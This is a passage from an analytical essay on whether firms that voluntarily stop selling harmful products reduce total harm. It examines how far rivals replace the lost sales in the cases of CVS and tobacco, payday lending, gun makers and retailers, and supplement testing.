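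These figures allow a rough check on the company's own. Non-daily smokers made up 22% of the sample but smoked less than 7.5% of its cigarettes, a limit calculated as if they smoked every day. A 10% cut in their smoking would therefore reduce total consumption by less than 0.75% in the cities where CVS was strongest. This leaves out anyone who quit altogether, but a fall much larger than 1% is still hard to believe. Other shops probably replaced at least three-quarters of CVS's sales, which is in the upper part of the range.

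### Why some smokers bought less

Nearly seven in ten American smokers say they want to quit, and many of them are trying not to buy cigarettes when they walk into a shop. Brennan explains the CVS result by saying that cigarette purchases "are often spontaneous" (quoted in Zillman, 2015, *CVS says its ban on tobacco products has already improved public health*). Smokers who are trying not to buy may be glad when a shop doesn't sell cigarettes, while those who don't want to quit buy them at the petrol station instead.

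In surveys cited by Phillips and colleagues, between 11% and 30% of cigarette purchases were unplanned. In one survey, a quarter of smokers said they sometimes bought on impulse because they saw a display. Daily smokers feel moderate cravings throughout the day, so one display adds little. For occasional smokers, seeing a pack may set off the craving, which fits the finding that only they cut down. Truth Initiative (2024) describes interviews in which smokers who had recently tried to quit called in-store advertising extremely tempting.

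If this is right, the total number of outlets matters more than the conduct of any one chain, and new sellers can undo the effect of one leaving. Dollar stores, which sell cheap household goods, were spreading across the American Southeast in the same years. University of Florida researchers found that smoking during pregnancy fell most in counties where the number of tobacco retailers had stayed flat or declined, according to UF Health. This is a correlation, though the researchers accounted for social differences between counties and for tobacco-control efforts.

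Publicity is a rival explanation. During CVS's quit-smoking campaign, visits to its clinics for quitting advice nearly doubled, and sales of nicotine patches temporarily rose by 4%. Glantz thought that the public message was "the actual intervention", more than the empty shelves. National publicity would have reached smokers in Colorado and Oregon too, so comparisons between states or counties remove its effect, but they can't remove the effect of posters in CVS's own windows. A second chain that stopped selling tobacco quietly might achieve less, but nobody has been able to test this because CVS is still the only national drugstore chain without tobacco, according to CVS Health's *Ten years ago, we left tobacco behind*.

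### Banks and Google leave payday lending

A payday loan is usually a few hundred dollars, which the borrower repays with a fee on the next payday. The fee is equivalent to an annual interest rate of several hundred percent, though it looks modest. Many borrowers can't repay in full, so they pay another fee to borrow again.

Several American banks used to sell their own version of the payday loan, called the deposit advance. A customer with a regular salary could borrow against the next payment into the account, and the bank collected the loan and its fee as soon as the money arrived. In November 2013 two federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued guidance that banks should check whether the customer could afford to repay and leave at least a month between advances. Early in 2014 Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Regions and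 Fifth Third announced that they would stop offering these loans.

The banks' withdrawal from deposit advances was only partly voluntary. Guidance isn't law, and a bank could have kept lending under the new conditions. But deposit advances made their money from repeated borrowing, which the conditions were meant to prevent, and few banks want to argue with their examiners. The withdrawal looks a little more like restraint at Regions and Fifth Third, because their main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had warned about deposit advances but hadn't joined the guidance.

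The guidance did not apply to payday shops, so they could take the banks' customers. They also charged more, typically around $15 for each $100 advanced, compared with around $10 at the banks. If harm were proportional to the fee, break-even displacement would be 10/15, or 67%, so the banks' exit would have made borrowers worse off once payday shops replaced more than two-thirds of the lending. The fee is a crude measure of harm, since it leaves out how often people borrow again and what happens when they can't repay. Still, critics of restraint have this situation in mind, where the cheaper and more closely supervised seller leaves first.

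In May 2016 Google, which sold advertising to payday lenders, announced that from July it would refuse advertisements for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with an annual rate of 36% or more. Lenders could still appear in the unpaid search results and advertise elsewhere. People who searched for "payday loan" were already looking for one, so the policy may have affected which lender they found more than whether they borrowed. It probably did more for people who searched for help with a bill and would otherwise have seen an advertisement for a loan.

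It is hard to tell how much Google's ban on payday loan ads reduced borrowing, because it took effect across the country on a single day and left no unaffected region for comparison. The closest alternative would be to compare states that allow payday lending with states that had already prohibited it, but this fails if online lenders were serving both. Google later extended similar limits to phone lending apps, where it controls much more than the advertising.

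### What borrowers did when a state closed every local lender

State laws show what happens to borrowers when all the local payday lenders close at once, though this differs from one firm choosing restraint. Fewer borrowers should switch to another lender after a law than after one firm's exit, because nearby competitors have closed too.

In July 2007 Oregon limited the cost of a payday loan to $10 per $100 and set a minimum term of 31 days, and most payday lenders left the state. In *Restricting consumer credit access*, Zinman (2010) surveyed payday borrowers there and in neighbouring Washington, which had no such cap, before and after the change. Borrowing fell in Oregon relative to Washington. Some former payday borrowers overdrew their bank accounts or paid bills late instead, which Zinman calls "plausibly inferior substitutes". The Oregon households' overall finances got worse.

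Payday lenders partly funded this study through the Consumer Credit Research Foundation, according to Credit Union Times (2008). The working paper's abstract also describes the effects as short-run. Households may need more than a few months to adjust to losing their usual source of cash, so Zinman's result could hold at first but no longer hold two years later.

In *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans*, Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016) compared many states with different laws, using surveys and administrative records. Bans reduced payday lending, but borrowers moved to other expensive credit, such as pawnshop loans, and not to credit cards. They may have had little choice. In a study cited by Quartz's *Banning payday loans sends desperate borrowers running to pawn shops*, 73% of payday borrowers had been refused credit, or offered less than they asked for, in the previous five years.

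The poorest payday borrowers switched less than others. They may have had nothing to pawn, in which case the ban left them without any credit. We can't tell from figures on borrowing whether that protected them or hurt them.

Some borrowers also replaced local payday loans with ones from elsewhere. McKernan, Ratcliffe and Kuehn (2010), in *Prohibitions, Price Caps, and Disclosures*, found that payday loan use was 35% lower in states that prohibited the loans. They point out that residents can still borrow online or drive across the state line. If the law explains the whole difference, about two-thirds of the borrowing continued despite a complete ban.

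Lenders also adapt. After Ohio passed a law against payday lending, the number of traditional payday lenders collapsed, but Quartz quotes a researcher, Ramirez, who thinks the law may have "simply shifted operating firms from one industry to another". A company with a shop, staff and a list of customers can apply for a pawnbroker's licence, so its capacity to lend can stay in the market.

### Whether less lending is a success

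Economists disagree about whether borrowers are worse off with fewer payday loans, whereas nobody in the cigarette debate thinks smokers are worse off for smoking less. The average payday loan may do more good than harm, which would make h_c, the careful firm's harm per unit in the harm formula, negative. In that case, a fall in lending is a loss, and any withdrawal makes things worse unless a better lender steps in.

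Baugh's *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* counts four earlier papers that conclude payday loans do more harm than good, five that conclude the opposite, and two that find little effect either way. Zinman wrote the Oregon study, which is among the five, and co-wrote a 2014 paper that found harm. Baugh's own evidence points to harm. In states where payday lending was illegal, households that lost their remaining access to the loans bounced 17% fewer cheques and spent 3% more on consumption. Oregon's borrowers overdrew their accounts more after losing access, so the two studies disagree about whether losing payday loans leads to more overdrawing or less.

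The studies may disagree because people borrow for different reasons. A family hit by a storm or a broken car has a brief need and can repay when things return to normal. Dobridge (2016) compared households' detailed spending with their access to payday lenders and found that access helped those in temporary distress, such as after extreme weather. But when a family's income falls short every month, each loan fee widens the next month's gap. A ban takes the loan away from both kinds of family, so a study's result will depend on how many of each it includes.

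People also disagree about whether borrowers understand what they are getting into. If borrowers expect to repay in two weeks and then go on borrowing for months, the lender is exploiting their mistake. Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked borrowers about this directly, and Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) discusses their results. Experienced borrowers were better than new ones at predicting whether they would borrow again. Many were also willing to pay for a modest limit on their own choices. The economists then used these findings in a model to evaluate policies by borrowers' own long-run preferences. In that model, both bans and tighter limits on loan size lowered welfare.

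This is stronger support for payday lending than the Oregon survey, because it allows for the possibility that people borrow against their own better judgement and still finds a benefit. But it is still a model, and its result depends on how much the loans help in an emergency and how bad the alternatives are. Marginal Revolution fairly points out that people can predict their own behaviour without liking it. For example, a drunk may correctly predict getting drunk again.

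### A habit and a need for cash

Going without the product was more clearly good for smokers than for borrowers. When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, the sales that no other store replaced were mostly to people who smoked lightly or wanted to quit, and they were better off without them. When payday lenders left Oregon, some people who didn't replace their loans paid bills late instead. Displacement counts only what other suppliers sell, so a household that misses an electricity bill instead of borrowing elsewhere is counted as a success. To measure the effect of restraint in lending, researchers have to track households' finances as well as their loans.

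Inconvenience also affects the two purchases differently. If the nearest cigarettes are a few streets away, a craving can fade before the smoker gets there. A borrower who needs $300 for Friday's rent will put up with a long drive or a worse lender to get it. If around two-thirds of payday borrowing survives when a state closes every shop, a single chain that closed while competitors on the same street stayed open would probably lose nearly all its customers to them.

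Some payday borrowers do resemble smokers who want to quit, in that they would pay to have their future borrowing limited. A lender that stayed in business could offer them that limit, or refuse to lend again until a month had passed, and still lend to a family whose car has broken down. But borrowers who wanted another loan straight away would be the most likely to go to a competitor, so these measures would protect the lender's own customers more than borrowers across the market.

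## Firearms: small market shares and organised retaliation

Unlike smokers when CVS stopped selling cigarettes, American gun owners have organised against firms that went further than the law required, and those firms lost sales they hadn't meant to give up.

### What Smith & Wesson promised

On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments. The company promised to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and to build a lock into every gun within two years, according to *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, a summary by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Each gun would also carry a second, hidden serial number, in case a criminal filed off the first. The company would spend 2% of its firearms revenue on "smart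 guns", which only an authorised user can fire, and change how it distributed and marketed its guns. HUD (2000) presented the distribution and marketing changes as a way to keep guns from children and criminals.

Smith & Wesson made these promises under pressure. It faced more than 30 lawsuits, according to Smoking Gun. The Treasury Department later said the talks began after President Clinton said the administration could support a class action by the country's 3,200 public housing authorities. In return, the governments that signed would drop their suits. The restraint was only partly voluntary, like Hospira's. Other gun makers also faced lawsuits, but only Smith & Wesson signed. HUD had telephoned five manufacturers and at first heard back from none.

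The day after the signing, HUD's secretary, Andrew Cuomo, also announced a reward: housing authorities buying guns would favour makers that adopted the same code (HUD (2000)). This preference could not have made up for a serious loss of private customers. In the year to April 2002, consumers bought about 65% of Smith & Wesson's handguns and American law enforcement agencies about 15%.

### The boycott

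Within three days, the chief lobbyist of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' organisation, called the agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA-ILA, *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out*, 2000). The NRA gave out the company's phone and fax numbers and its chief executive's email address, according to the news article *Smith & Wesson Retools Image as Lawsuits Falter*. Gun owners sent hostile messages and used web forums to call for a boycott.

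Dealers joined in. About 22,000 retailers stocked the brand, according to Hausman in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*. Dealers were most offended that Smith & Wesson would sell only through authorised retailers, who had to accept conditions. One Baltimore dealer, who sat on the NRA's board, took the company's revolvers off the shelves and stopped ordering new ones. Even a customer who had never heard of the agreement would then have bought another brand there.

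In April the company published a "clarification", under which dealers had to follow the rules only when selling Smith & Wesson products. It also conceded that most of the agreement described its existing practices. The Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). The company had angered its customers with promises that required little of it and that some of its natural allies thought worthless.

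Its audited accounts, published by Saf-T-Hammer (2001), the firm that later bought it, give sales by region:

| Net sales, $ million | Year to April 2000 | Year to April 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.5 | 55.6 | −42% |
| Europe and Asia | 13.1 | 9.1 | −30% |
| Latin America and others | 3.3 | 6.0 | +80% |
| Total | 112.0 | 70.7 | −37% |

A company spokesman put the fall at roughly half (Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*, 2001), but the accounts show a smaller one. The boycott doesn't explain all of it. Handgun sales were falling across the country as crime declined, and sales at one of Georgia's biggest gun shops had dropped about 20% in a year (ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*). Smith & Wesson's sales also fell by 30% in Europe and Asia, where few customers can have cared about an American political dispute.

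If American sales would have fallen by 20% anyway, the boycott cost the company about $21 million, or roughly half of the domestic decline. This is only a rough guess, because one shop is a poor guide to a national market. But Smith & Wesson clearly did worse than its closest competitor. In the summer of 2000, Sturm, Ruger overtook it in handgun sales, and in October Smith & Wesson laid off about 125 workers.

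### The sale of the company

In May 2001 the British group Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million. Tomkins had paid $112 million for it in 1987, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Smith & Wesson Sold*. The buyer, Saf-T-Hammer, designed gun locks and had sold $36,735 worth of goods in the previous year.

The two prices, often cited as a measure of the boycott's effect, exaggerate it. Saf-T-Hammer also guaranteed $30 million that Smith & Wesson still owed Tomkins (Saf-T-Hammer's *Form 8-K* (2001)), and it took on a company with dozens of lawsuits pending. Tomkins wanted to leave the business anyway. Smith & Wesson was the last unsold part of a division that Tomkins was breaking up, according to The Auto Channel (2001).

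The agreement didn't last. Smith & Wesson said in its annual report that it didn't consider the agreement legally binding and that HUD, by then under President Bush, had informally confirmed that it wouldn't enforce it (*Form 10-KSB* (2002)). The lawsuits hadn't ended as promised either. In June 2000 HUD had announced that Philadelphia would join 17 local governments that had dropped their suits (*Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000)). But two years later the company reported that, of the nine cities and counties that had sued it and signed the agreement, none had permanently dismissed its claims on the agreed terms.

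The same report warned that having to comply with the agreement could hurt handgun sales, particularly because no competitor had made a similar one. Smith & Wesson's sales recovered to $98.5 million in the year to April 2003 (*Form 10-KSB*, 2003), which was 88% of their level before the boycott. Gun owners may have forgiven the company under its new American management, but many Americans also bought guns after the attacks of September 2001.

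### What a boycott does to total harm

The harm formula used for oil and cigarettes counts only the sales that a firm chooses to give up, but Smith & Wesson planned to sell as many guns as before and make each one a little safer.

Suppose a firm sells Q guns and reduces the harm per gun from h to h_c. Boycotters then take b of those sales to rivals, whose guns do harm h_r. Total harm changes by:

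b × (h_r − h) − (Q − b) × (h − h_c)

If the rivals' guns are exactly as harmful as the firm's used to be, customers who switch to them add no harm, and the boycott only reduces the benefit. A firm that loses 40% of its customers still achieves 60% of the improvement it hoped for. If the rivals' guns were already more harmful, the boycott can raise total harm above its original level. With 40% of customers gone, this happens when the gap in harm between the rivals' guns and the firm's old ones is more than 1.5 times the improvement.

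Smith & Wesson was already doing most of what it promised, so it improved little, and its main rivals sold comparable handguns. The boycott therefore probably neither raised nor lowered total harm by much. It may have mattered more as a warning to other manufacturers, though they had shown little interest in an agreement even before the boycott.

### Dick's Sporting Goods

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later Dick's Sporting Goods, the country's largest sports retailer, stopped selling assault-style rifles at its 35 Field & Stream stores. It had already removed them from its main stores after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012. Dick's also raised its minimum age for buying any gun to 21, and some other retailers did the same.

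Dick's chief executive, Edward Stack, wrote that being one of the four biggest American gun sellers "made us part of the problem", according to Fortune (2019). But the country had roughly 64,000 licensed gun dealers, and the Field & Stream stores made up only about one in 1,800 of them. This count overstates buyers' choice because many dealers are tiny, but few people who wanted such a rifle would have had trouble finding another shop. Manufacturers could also supply as many as those shops ordered, so displacement was probably close to 1.

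Dick's also destroyed about $5 million worth of unsold rifles instead of returning them to the manufacturers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). That kept those guns out of other shops, though the manufacturers could easily make more.

There are three estimates of what the policy cost in lost sales:

- Dick's own figure was about $150 million, or 1.7% of annual revenue (Bloomberg News' *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019)).
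- Stack had predicted a loss of about a quarter of a billion dollars and later said the prediction was "pretty close" (International Business Times).
- Fortune gives about $300 million for 2018, which it attributes to customers leaving for Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers.

On the same revenue base, the two higher figures are 2.8% and 3.4%. The estimates may differ in what they include, since hunters who came in for a gun also bought boots and jackets, and some customers stopped shopping at Dick's altogether out of anger. Guns have slim profit margins, so losing gun sales hurt Dick's less than losing the hunters as customers. For the public, the gun sales matter more, because a boycotter who buys football boots elsewhere costs Dick's money but harms nobody.

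Dick's same-store sales, which leave out newly opened shops, fell by 3.1% in the 2018 financial year. The gun policy was only one of the causes. Dick's was also cutting back on electronics, and the clothing brand Under Armour had begun selling through more of Dick's competitors. Demand for guns had also weakened across the country after the 2016 election, when buyers stopped worrying about new federal restrictions. The following year, same-store sales rose by 3.7%.

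The share price followed a similar path. It fell by about 11% on one day in March 2019, when Dick's published a disappointing profit forecast, and jumped by nearly a fifth in November, after the company's best quarter for sales growth in six years. It ended 2019 well above its level of February 2018. This suggests that the gun policy did no lasting damage, but it doesn't show that investors liked the policy, because a share price reflects the whole business.

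Dick's removed guns from 125 stores in 2019 and announced in March 2020 that it would remove them from another 440. These removals are harder to call restraint, because the company had first tried removing hunting goods from ten stores where sales were poor. International Business Times describes that trial as separate from the Parkland decision. Dick's then extended the change to more stores where hunting goods sold badly. A retailer with no view on guns might have done the same, so only part of the change should count towards what restraint achieved.

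### Walmart and ammunition

Walmart's decision in September 2019 involved a much larger market share. After two fatal shootings at its stores within a week, in El Paso, Texas, and Southaven, Mississippi, the company announced that it would stop selling handgun ammunition, and some rifle ammunition that also fits military-style weapons, once its existing stock ran out. It also ended handgun sales in Alaska, the last state where it sold them (Walmart (2019)).

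Walmart sold only about 2% of American firearms, according to Fortune (2019), but about 20% of the ammunition. It expected its ammunition share to fall to between 6% and 9%, and to drift towards 6% over time (ABC13's *Walmart to stop selling handgun ammunition*). It therefore expected to give up between 11% and 14% of the national ammunition market.

This forecast covers only Walmart's share, and total sales depend on how much of its lost business other shops replaced. With the example elasticities used earlier (0.5 for demand and 2 for rivals' supply), rivals would replace 76% of a small withdrawal by a firm with 20% of the market. Applied to Walmart, that implies a fall of about 3% in national ammunition sales. This is only a plausible estimate, because nobody has measured these elasticities for ammunition and Walmart's withdrawal isn't small.

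The NRA responded to the news with "Way to act like Dick's, Walmart" in *Walmart Clamps Down on Firearm and Ammunition Sales* (2019). Customers seem to have objected less. Two months later, Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, told CNBC that the company had received a little blowback but not much, according to GunsAmerica's *Walmart CEO on Blowback from Customers after Halting Ammo Sales* (2019).

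### Whether fewer people died

No published study isolates the effect of the decisions Dick's and Walmart made in 2018 and 2019 on total gun sales, injuries or deaths. The changes at Dick's were too small to show up in national figures. Walmart's might have been large enough, but the pandemic began six months later and Americans bought record numbers of guns, so simply comparing the figures before and after would not isolate Walmart's effect.

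The best evidence comes from Walmart's 1994 decision to stop selling handguns in its stores. In *The Walmart Effect*, Ayres, Shelley and Vars (2021) compared how death rates changed in counties with and without a Walmart. They estimate that the decision cut the suicide rate in the affected counties by between 3.3% and 7.5% from 1994 to 2005, or 425 to 998 fewer deaths a year. The homicide rate didn't change.

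This pattern makes sense if a suicidal crisis, like a smoker's craving, can pass before the person finds another shop. People planning a murder may be more determined, or may not buy from shops at all. If so, the share of sales that rivals replace is a poor measure of the benefit, because even if they replaced nearly all of the handgun sales, the few they didn't replace could include the most dangerous ones. The break-even calculation doesn't capture this because it uses the average harm per sale.

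The size of the effect is harder to believe. Guns accounted for nearly 60% of American suicides at the time. If only gun suicides fell, the change at one chain must have cut them by about 6% to 13% in those counties, even though most people who shoot themselves don't use a newly bought gun. The Brady Act also took effect in February 1994. It introduced federal background checks and a waiting period for handguns, and its effect varied by state. The number of licensed dealers fell steeply during the same years. Both changes may have affected some counties more than others.

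The results for Walmart's later decisions are weaker. In 2006 it stopped selling guns, by then mostly rifles and shotguns, at about 59% of its stores, and in 2011 it resumed sales at some of them. Ayres and colleagues found no robust effect of either change on suicide or homicide overall. They did find that suicides fell in counties where the guns never came back. But Walmart chose which stores would sell guns again, so those counties may have differed from the others in ways that also affected suicide.

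NPR's Alina Selyukh reported the concern that restraint by big retailers makes buyers less safe by sending them to private sellers and online markets, where regulation is looser. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks, while private sellers in many states don't have to. However, the rivals that Fortune names as having gained from Dick's policy were mostly licensed shops, which must run the same check. Private sellers are among the easiest alternatives for 18-year-olds whom Dick's turned away, but nobody has counted how many went to them.

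### The industry and the states respond

In May 2018 the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, expelled Dick's, which had by then hired lobbyists to press for gun control. The manufacturers Mossberg and Springfield Armory stopped supplying it. Usually a retailer gives up a product and its suppliers look for other outlets, but here some suppliers cut off a retailer that still wanted to sell hunting guns.

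State governments could retaliate more forcefully, because they are large customers of banks. In the spring of 2018 Citigroup began requiring the retailers it did business with to sell guns only to people who were at least 21 and had passed a background check. Bank of America said it would stop lending to companies that made military-style guns for civilians. That August, Louisiana's bond commission voted to exclude both banks from a $600 million road-building deal.

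Texas went further in 2021 with Senate Bill 19, which requires companies with ten or more employees to confirm in writing that they don't discriminate against the gun industry if they want a public contract worth at least $100,000. In 2023 the state's attorney general decided that Citigroup's policy did discriminate, which shut the bank out of most public bond sales in Texas. Citigroup dropped the policy in June 2025. An AI company has since faced government retaliation too.

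The Texas law also cost Texas taxpayers money. Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022), studied it together with a similar law protecting fossil fuel companies. Several of the largest banks left the state's bond market, and cities and school districts paid higher interest because there were fewer bidders. Garrett and Ivanov estimated the extra cost at $303 million to $532 million on the $32 billion borrowed in the first eight months. But that cost was spread over many taxpayers who may never have noticed it, while Citigroup could see exactly which deals it was losing.

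### Why retaliation was cheap

A boycott usually fails because each person who joins gives something up and has little effect alone. Smith & Wesson's customers gave up almost nothing, because they could buy a Ruger or Taurus revolver of similar quality. Dealers who dropped the brand could sell the same customers another one they already stocked.

The NRA and the forums solved the remaining problem of getting enough people to act at once. Many gun owners also saw the agreement as a betrayal by one of their own, so they had a reason to act even if nobody else did. Smokers had no comparable organisation and little loyalty to CVS as a place to buy cigarettes.

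Retaliation hurts a firm more when it relies heavily on the people it has offended. Handguns brought in about three-quarters of Smith & Wesson's revenue, and most of its sales were to private American buyers. At Dick's, most customers came for trainers and team sports, so the company could lose many of its hunters for good and still grow the next year. Walmart was safer still, because a gun owner who boycotted it would have had to buy groceries elsewhere every week, often at higher prices.

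## Supplements: buyers who cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones

Gun owners could read what Smith & Wesson had promised and punish the company for it, but people who buy dietary supplements usually can't tell whether the seller has taken any care. A capsule of ginseng looks much like a capsule of rice flour, and many people would feel no different after taking either. A careful maker can therefore lose out even though nobody objects to what it does, because testing costs money and shoppers can't tell whether it was done.

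### Why care may earn nothing

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of this problem and uses second-hand cars as its example. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so some owners of good cars decide not to sell. That lowers the average value of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less and more good cars leave the market.

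The same can happen to supplements. Suppose buyers would pay up to $20 for a bottle they knew to be genuine and nothing for a worthless one. A careful brand spends $12 a bottle on real ingredients and laboratory tests, while a careless brand spends $3 on filler. If 70% of bottles are genuine and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay at most 70% of $20, or $14. At that price, the careful brand earns $2 a bottle and the careless brand earns $11. That profit attracts more careless brands. Once fewer than 60% of bottles are genuine, buyers will pay less than $12, so the careful brand loses money on every sale and must stop testing or leave the market. A careless brand can force this choice sooner by charging $11, which the careful brand can't match without a loss, as long as buyers don't take the low price as a warning.

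Real shoppers may be more trusting than the buyers in Akerlof's model. If they believe every label, prices stay high and careful brands survive, but careless brands make more money on each bottle.

A regulator could prevent this by checking products before they go on sale. In the United States, the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell supplements without the approval that a new drug needs, and they don't have to register each product with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The market has since grown from 4,000 products to an estimated 100,000, according to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026). A bill to create a register was still in committee in mid-2026. Under the bill, the government could seize unlisted products as "misbranded", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

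The FDA does set manufacturing standards and inspect factories. ConsumerLab, a company that tests supplements, reports in *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) that about half of the 800 factories inspected in fiscal year 2025 received letters indicating that they had broken those standards. Inspectors may have concentrated on factories they already suspected, so the rate could be lower among factories they didn't inspect.

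### What CVS and GNC did

In May 2019, nearly five years after it stopped selling cigarettes, CVS began requiring outside testing of every vitamin and supplement it sold, in its shops and online. CVS Health's *CVS Pharmacy Launches 'Tested to Be Trusted' Program for Vitamins and Supplements* (2019) says the tests checked whether the ingredients matched the label, and that about 100 of the 1,400 products tested (7%), from 152 brands, failed. Those products got a new label or a new formula, or CVS stopped selling them.

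The shop should lose few customers by applying this quality threshold, because nobody wants a capsule that contains too little of its ingredient. Shoppers who can't find a failed brand will probably buy one that passed from the same shelf. But shops that don't test may still sell the failed brand, and their customers can't tell from the 7% figure which brands to avoid.

GNC, a chain of supplement shops, had less choice. In February 2015 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, told it, Target, Walgreens and Walmart to stop selling certain store-brand herbal supplements. His office had commissioned DNA barcoding, which identifies a plant by comparing its DNA with reference sequences. Only 21% of the tests found DNA from a plant listed on the label, according to the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Asks Major Retailers To Halt Sales Of Certain Herbal Supplements*. The Christian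 Science Monitor's *Ginseng or a rice filler?* reports that there were 390 tests on 78 samples and that the figure for Walmart was 4%. All four retailers halted sales of some products, according to Fortune (2015).

The 21% figure doesn't mean the other products were fake. Many herbal supplements are extracts, and processing can destroy a plant's DNA while leaving the chemicals people buy it for. The Council for Responsible Nutrition (2015), an industry association, said barcoding was the wrong test for herbal supplements. It had an interest in saying so, but Pieter Cohen, a Harvard doctor who studies supplement safety, also found the results hard to accept and thought the tests might have missed plants that were there. Such a test can't help careful sellers, because their products may fail too.

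In March 2015, GNC reached an agreement with New York Attorney General Schneiderman. It promised to use DNA barcoding on plants before processing, to test for the eight most common allergens, and to send the state a report every six months. Like Smith & Wesson's promises, these were only partly voluntary. *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Agreement With GNC To Implement Landmark Reforms* (2015) says that the steps applied to all of GNC's more than 6,000 stores and went further than federal rules required. It also says that GNC had been following the FDA's manufacturing rules all along.

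GNC put its herbal products back on sale in New York and said it expected the agreement to lead to stricter minimum standards across the industry, according to Nutraceuticals World (2015). GNC had a commercial reason to want stricter standards, since its competitors would then have to pay for testing too. The manufacturer NBTY made its own agreement with New York in 2016 (Fortune, 2016), but Schneiderman had tested its products too.

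### Tests of supplements sold online

Products from unfamiliar brands on Amazon do much worse in tests than those at CVS. The most regular tester is NOW, a supplement manufacturer that competes with the brands it tests. *NOW testing of oregano oil sold on Amazon yields 'disappointing' results* (NutraIngredients, 2026) and *Nearly Half of Vitamin C Gummies in NOW's Latest Testing Round Fail* (McEvoy, 2026) describe two recent rounds. The table also includes tests by SuppCo, a company that rates supplements. *What We Learned Testing 44 Supplements Purchased on Amazon.com* (Michlewicz and Glenn) summarises those tests.

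| Tester | Products bought on Amazon | Failed | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOW, April 2026 | 35 oregano oils | 21 (60%) | Six had no detectable active ingredient |
| NOW, August 2026 | 25 vitamin C gummies from lesser-known brands | 12 (48%) | All 12 had little or no vitamin C |
| NOW, August 2026 | 5 vitamin C gummies from established brands | 0 | NOW had expected all five to pass |
| SuppCo, 2025 | 44 best-sellers containing one of four popular ingredients | 22 (50%) | 20 had 0–3% of the claimed amount |

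Neither tester is neutral. NOW gains when shoppers distrust its competitors, and *NOW Testing of St. John's Wort Reveals Widespread Failure* (Munson, 2025) reports that every product except NOW's own failed the company's 2025 tests of the herb. A NOW executive told Taste for Life that the company tests only lesser-known brands sold online, so its failure rates don't apply to everything on Amazon. SuppCo tested best-sellers, so its result is harder to dismiss as a problem of obscure brands, but it also has more to offer shoppers if they distrust labels. However, NOW also had an independent laboratory test the gummies, and some of the shortfalls are too large to blame on measurement error. Five gummy brands advertised at least 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C per gummy but had less than two milligrams.

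Publishing bad results doesn't necessarily drive a brand off the market. One brand of CoQ10, a compound many people take for their heart, failed NOW's tests in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, with less than half its claimed strength each time. It was still on sale afterwards, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Independent testing program reveals subpar quality of dietary supplements sold on Amazon*.

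### Amazon's testing rules

Amazon has since tightened its rules. In April 2024 it began requiring outside verification for weight-loss, sexual-enhancement and sports products, with laboratories sending the results straight to Amazon (NutraIngredients' *The rule of 3* (2024)). It added joint-health products in 2025. Since early 2026 every supplement on its American site has had to come from a factory with an outside certificate of good manufacturing practice. Amazon doesn't accept an FDA inspection in place of the certificate.

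According to Food Label Maker's *Amazon’s Supplement Update 2026*, the certificate covers the factory, and only five high-risk categories (counting bodybuilding and sports nutrition separately) also need product tests. Ordinary vitamin C gummies and oregano oil aren't among them. A good factory should notice when a gummy contains no vitamin C, but ConsumerLab's president, Tod Cooperman, pointed out in 2015 that the FDA's rules let companies choose their own tests and set their own standards.

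Where Amazon requires product tests, sellers send samples to the laboratory, according to Quattrone, Boiani and Melanson's *Amazon's Third-Party Supplement Testing Mandate Explained*. A dishonest seller could send a good batch and then sell a worse one. Repeat tests would make this harder, but two approved testers give different accounts of whether Amazon requires them. NSF's *FAQ* says a test is valid for a year, while Intertek's *Amazon Dietary Supplement Compliance* (2026) says a product that has passed needs an annual review but no retest.

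Amazon enforces the rules to some extent. Intertek lists missing factory certificates and failed ingredient tests among the common reasons Amazon removes a product. PPC Land reports that Amazon also warned sellers that, from 31 March 2026, it might deactivate listings that exaggerated an ingredient's weight. But NOW bought the failing gummies in June 2026, months after the factory rule began. Some of those brands may not have reached their deadline, since Amazon is contacting sellers in stages and usually gives them 90 days. Others may have had a valid certificate. Food Label Maker says that experts disagree about whether Amazon will remove many products, since it would lose sales too. A count of removals would help settle this, but Amazon doesn't appear to publish one.

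### Banned drugs that stayed on sale

A weak vitamin wastes the buyer's money, but a hidden drug can do much more harm. A diet pill that secretly contains an appetite suppressant may also work better than a purely herbal one. Buyers can notice that difference without knowing its cause, so if a careful shop refuses to sell the pill, they have a reason to look for it elsewhere.

Sibutramine, an appetite suppressant, left the American market in 2010 because of its risks to the heart. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, a 2018 study of FDA warnings, found it in 269 of 317 adulterated weight-loss supplements, or 85%. Some of those warnings may date from before 2010, but *Systematic review of undeclared prohibited substances and pharmacological adulterants in dietary supplements*, published in 2026, still lists sibutramine among the undeclared substances that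 researchers detect most often, along with the stimulants DMAA and octodrine.

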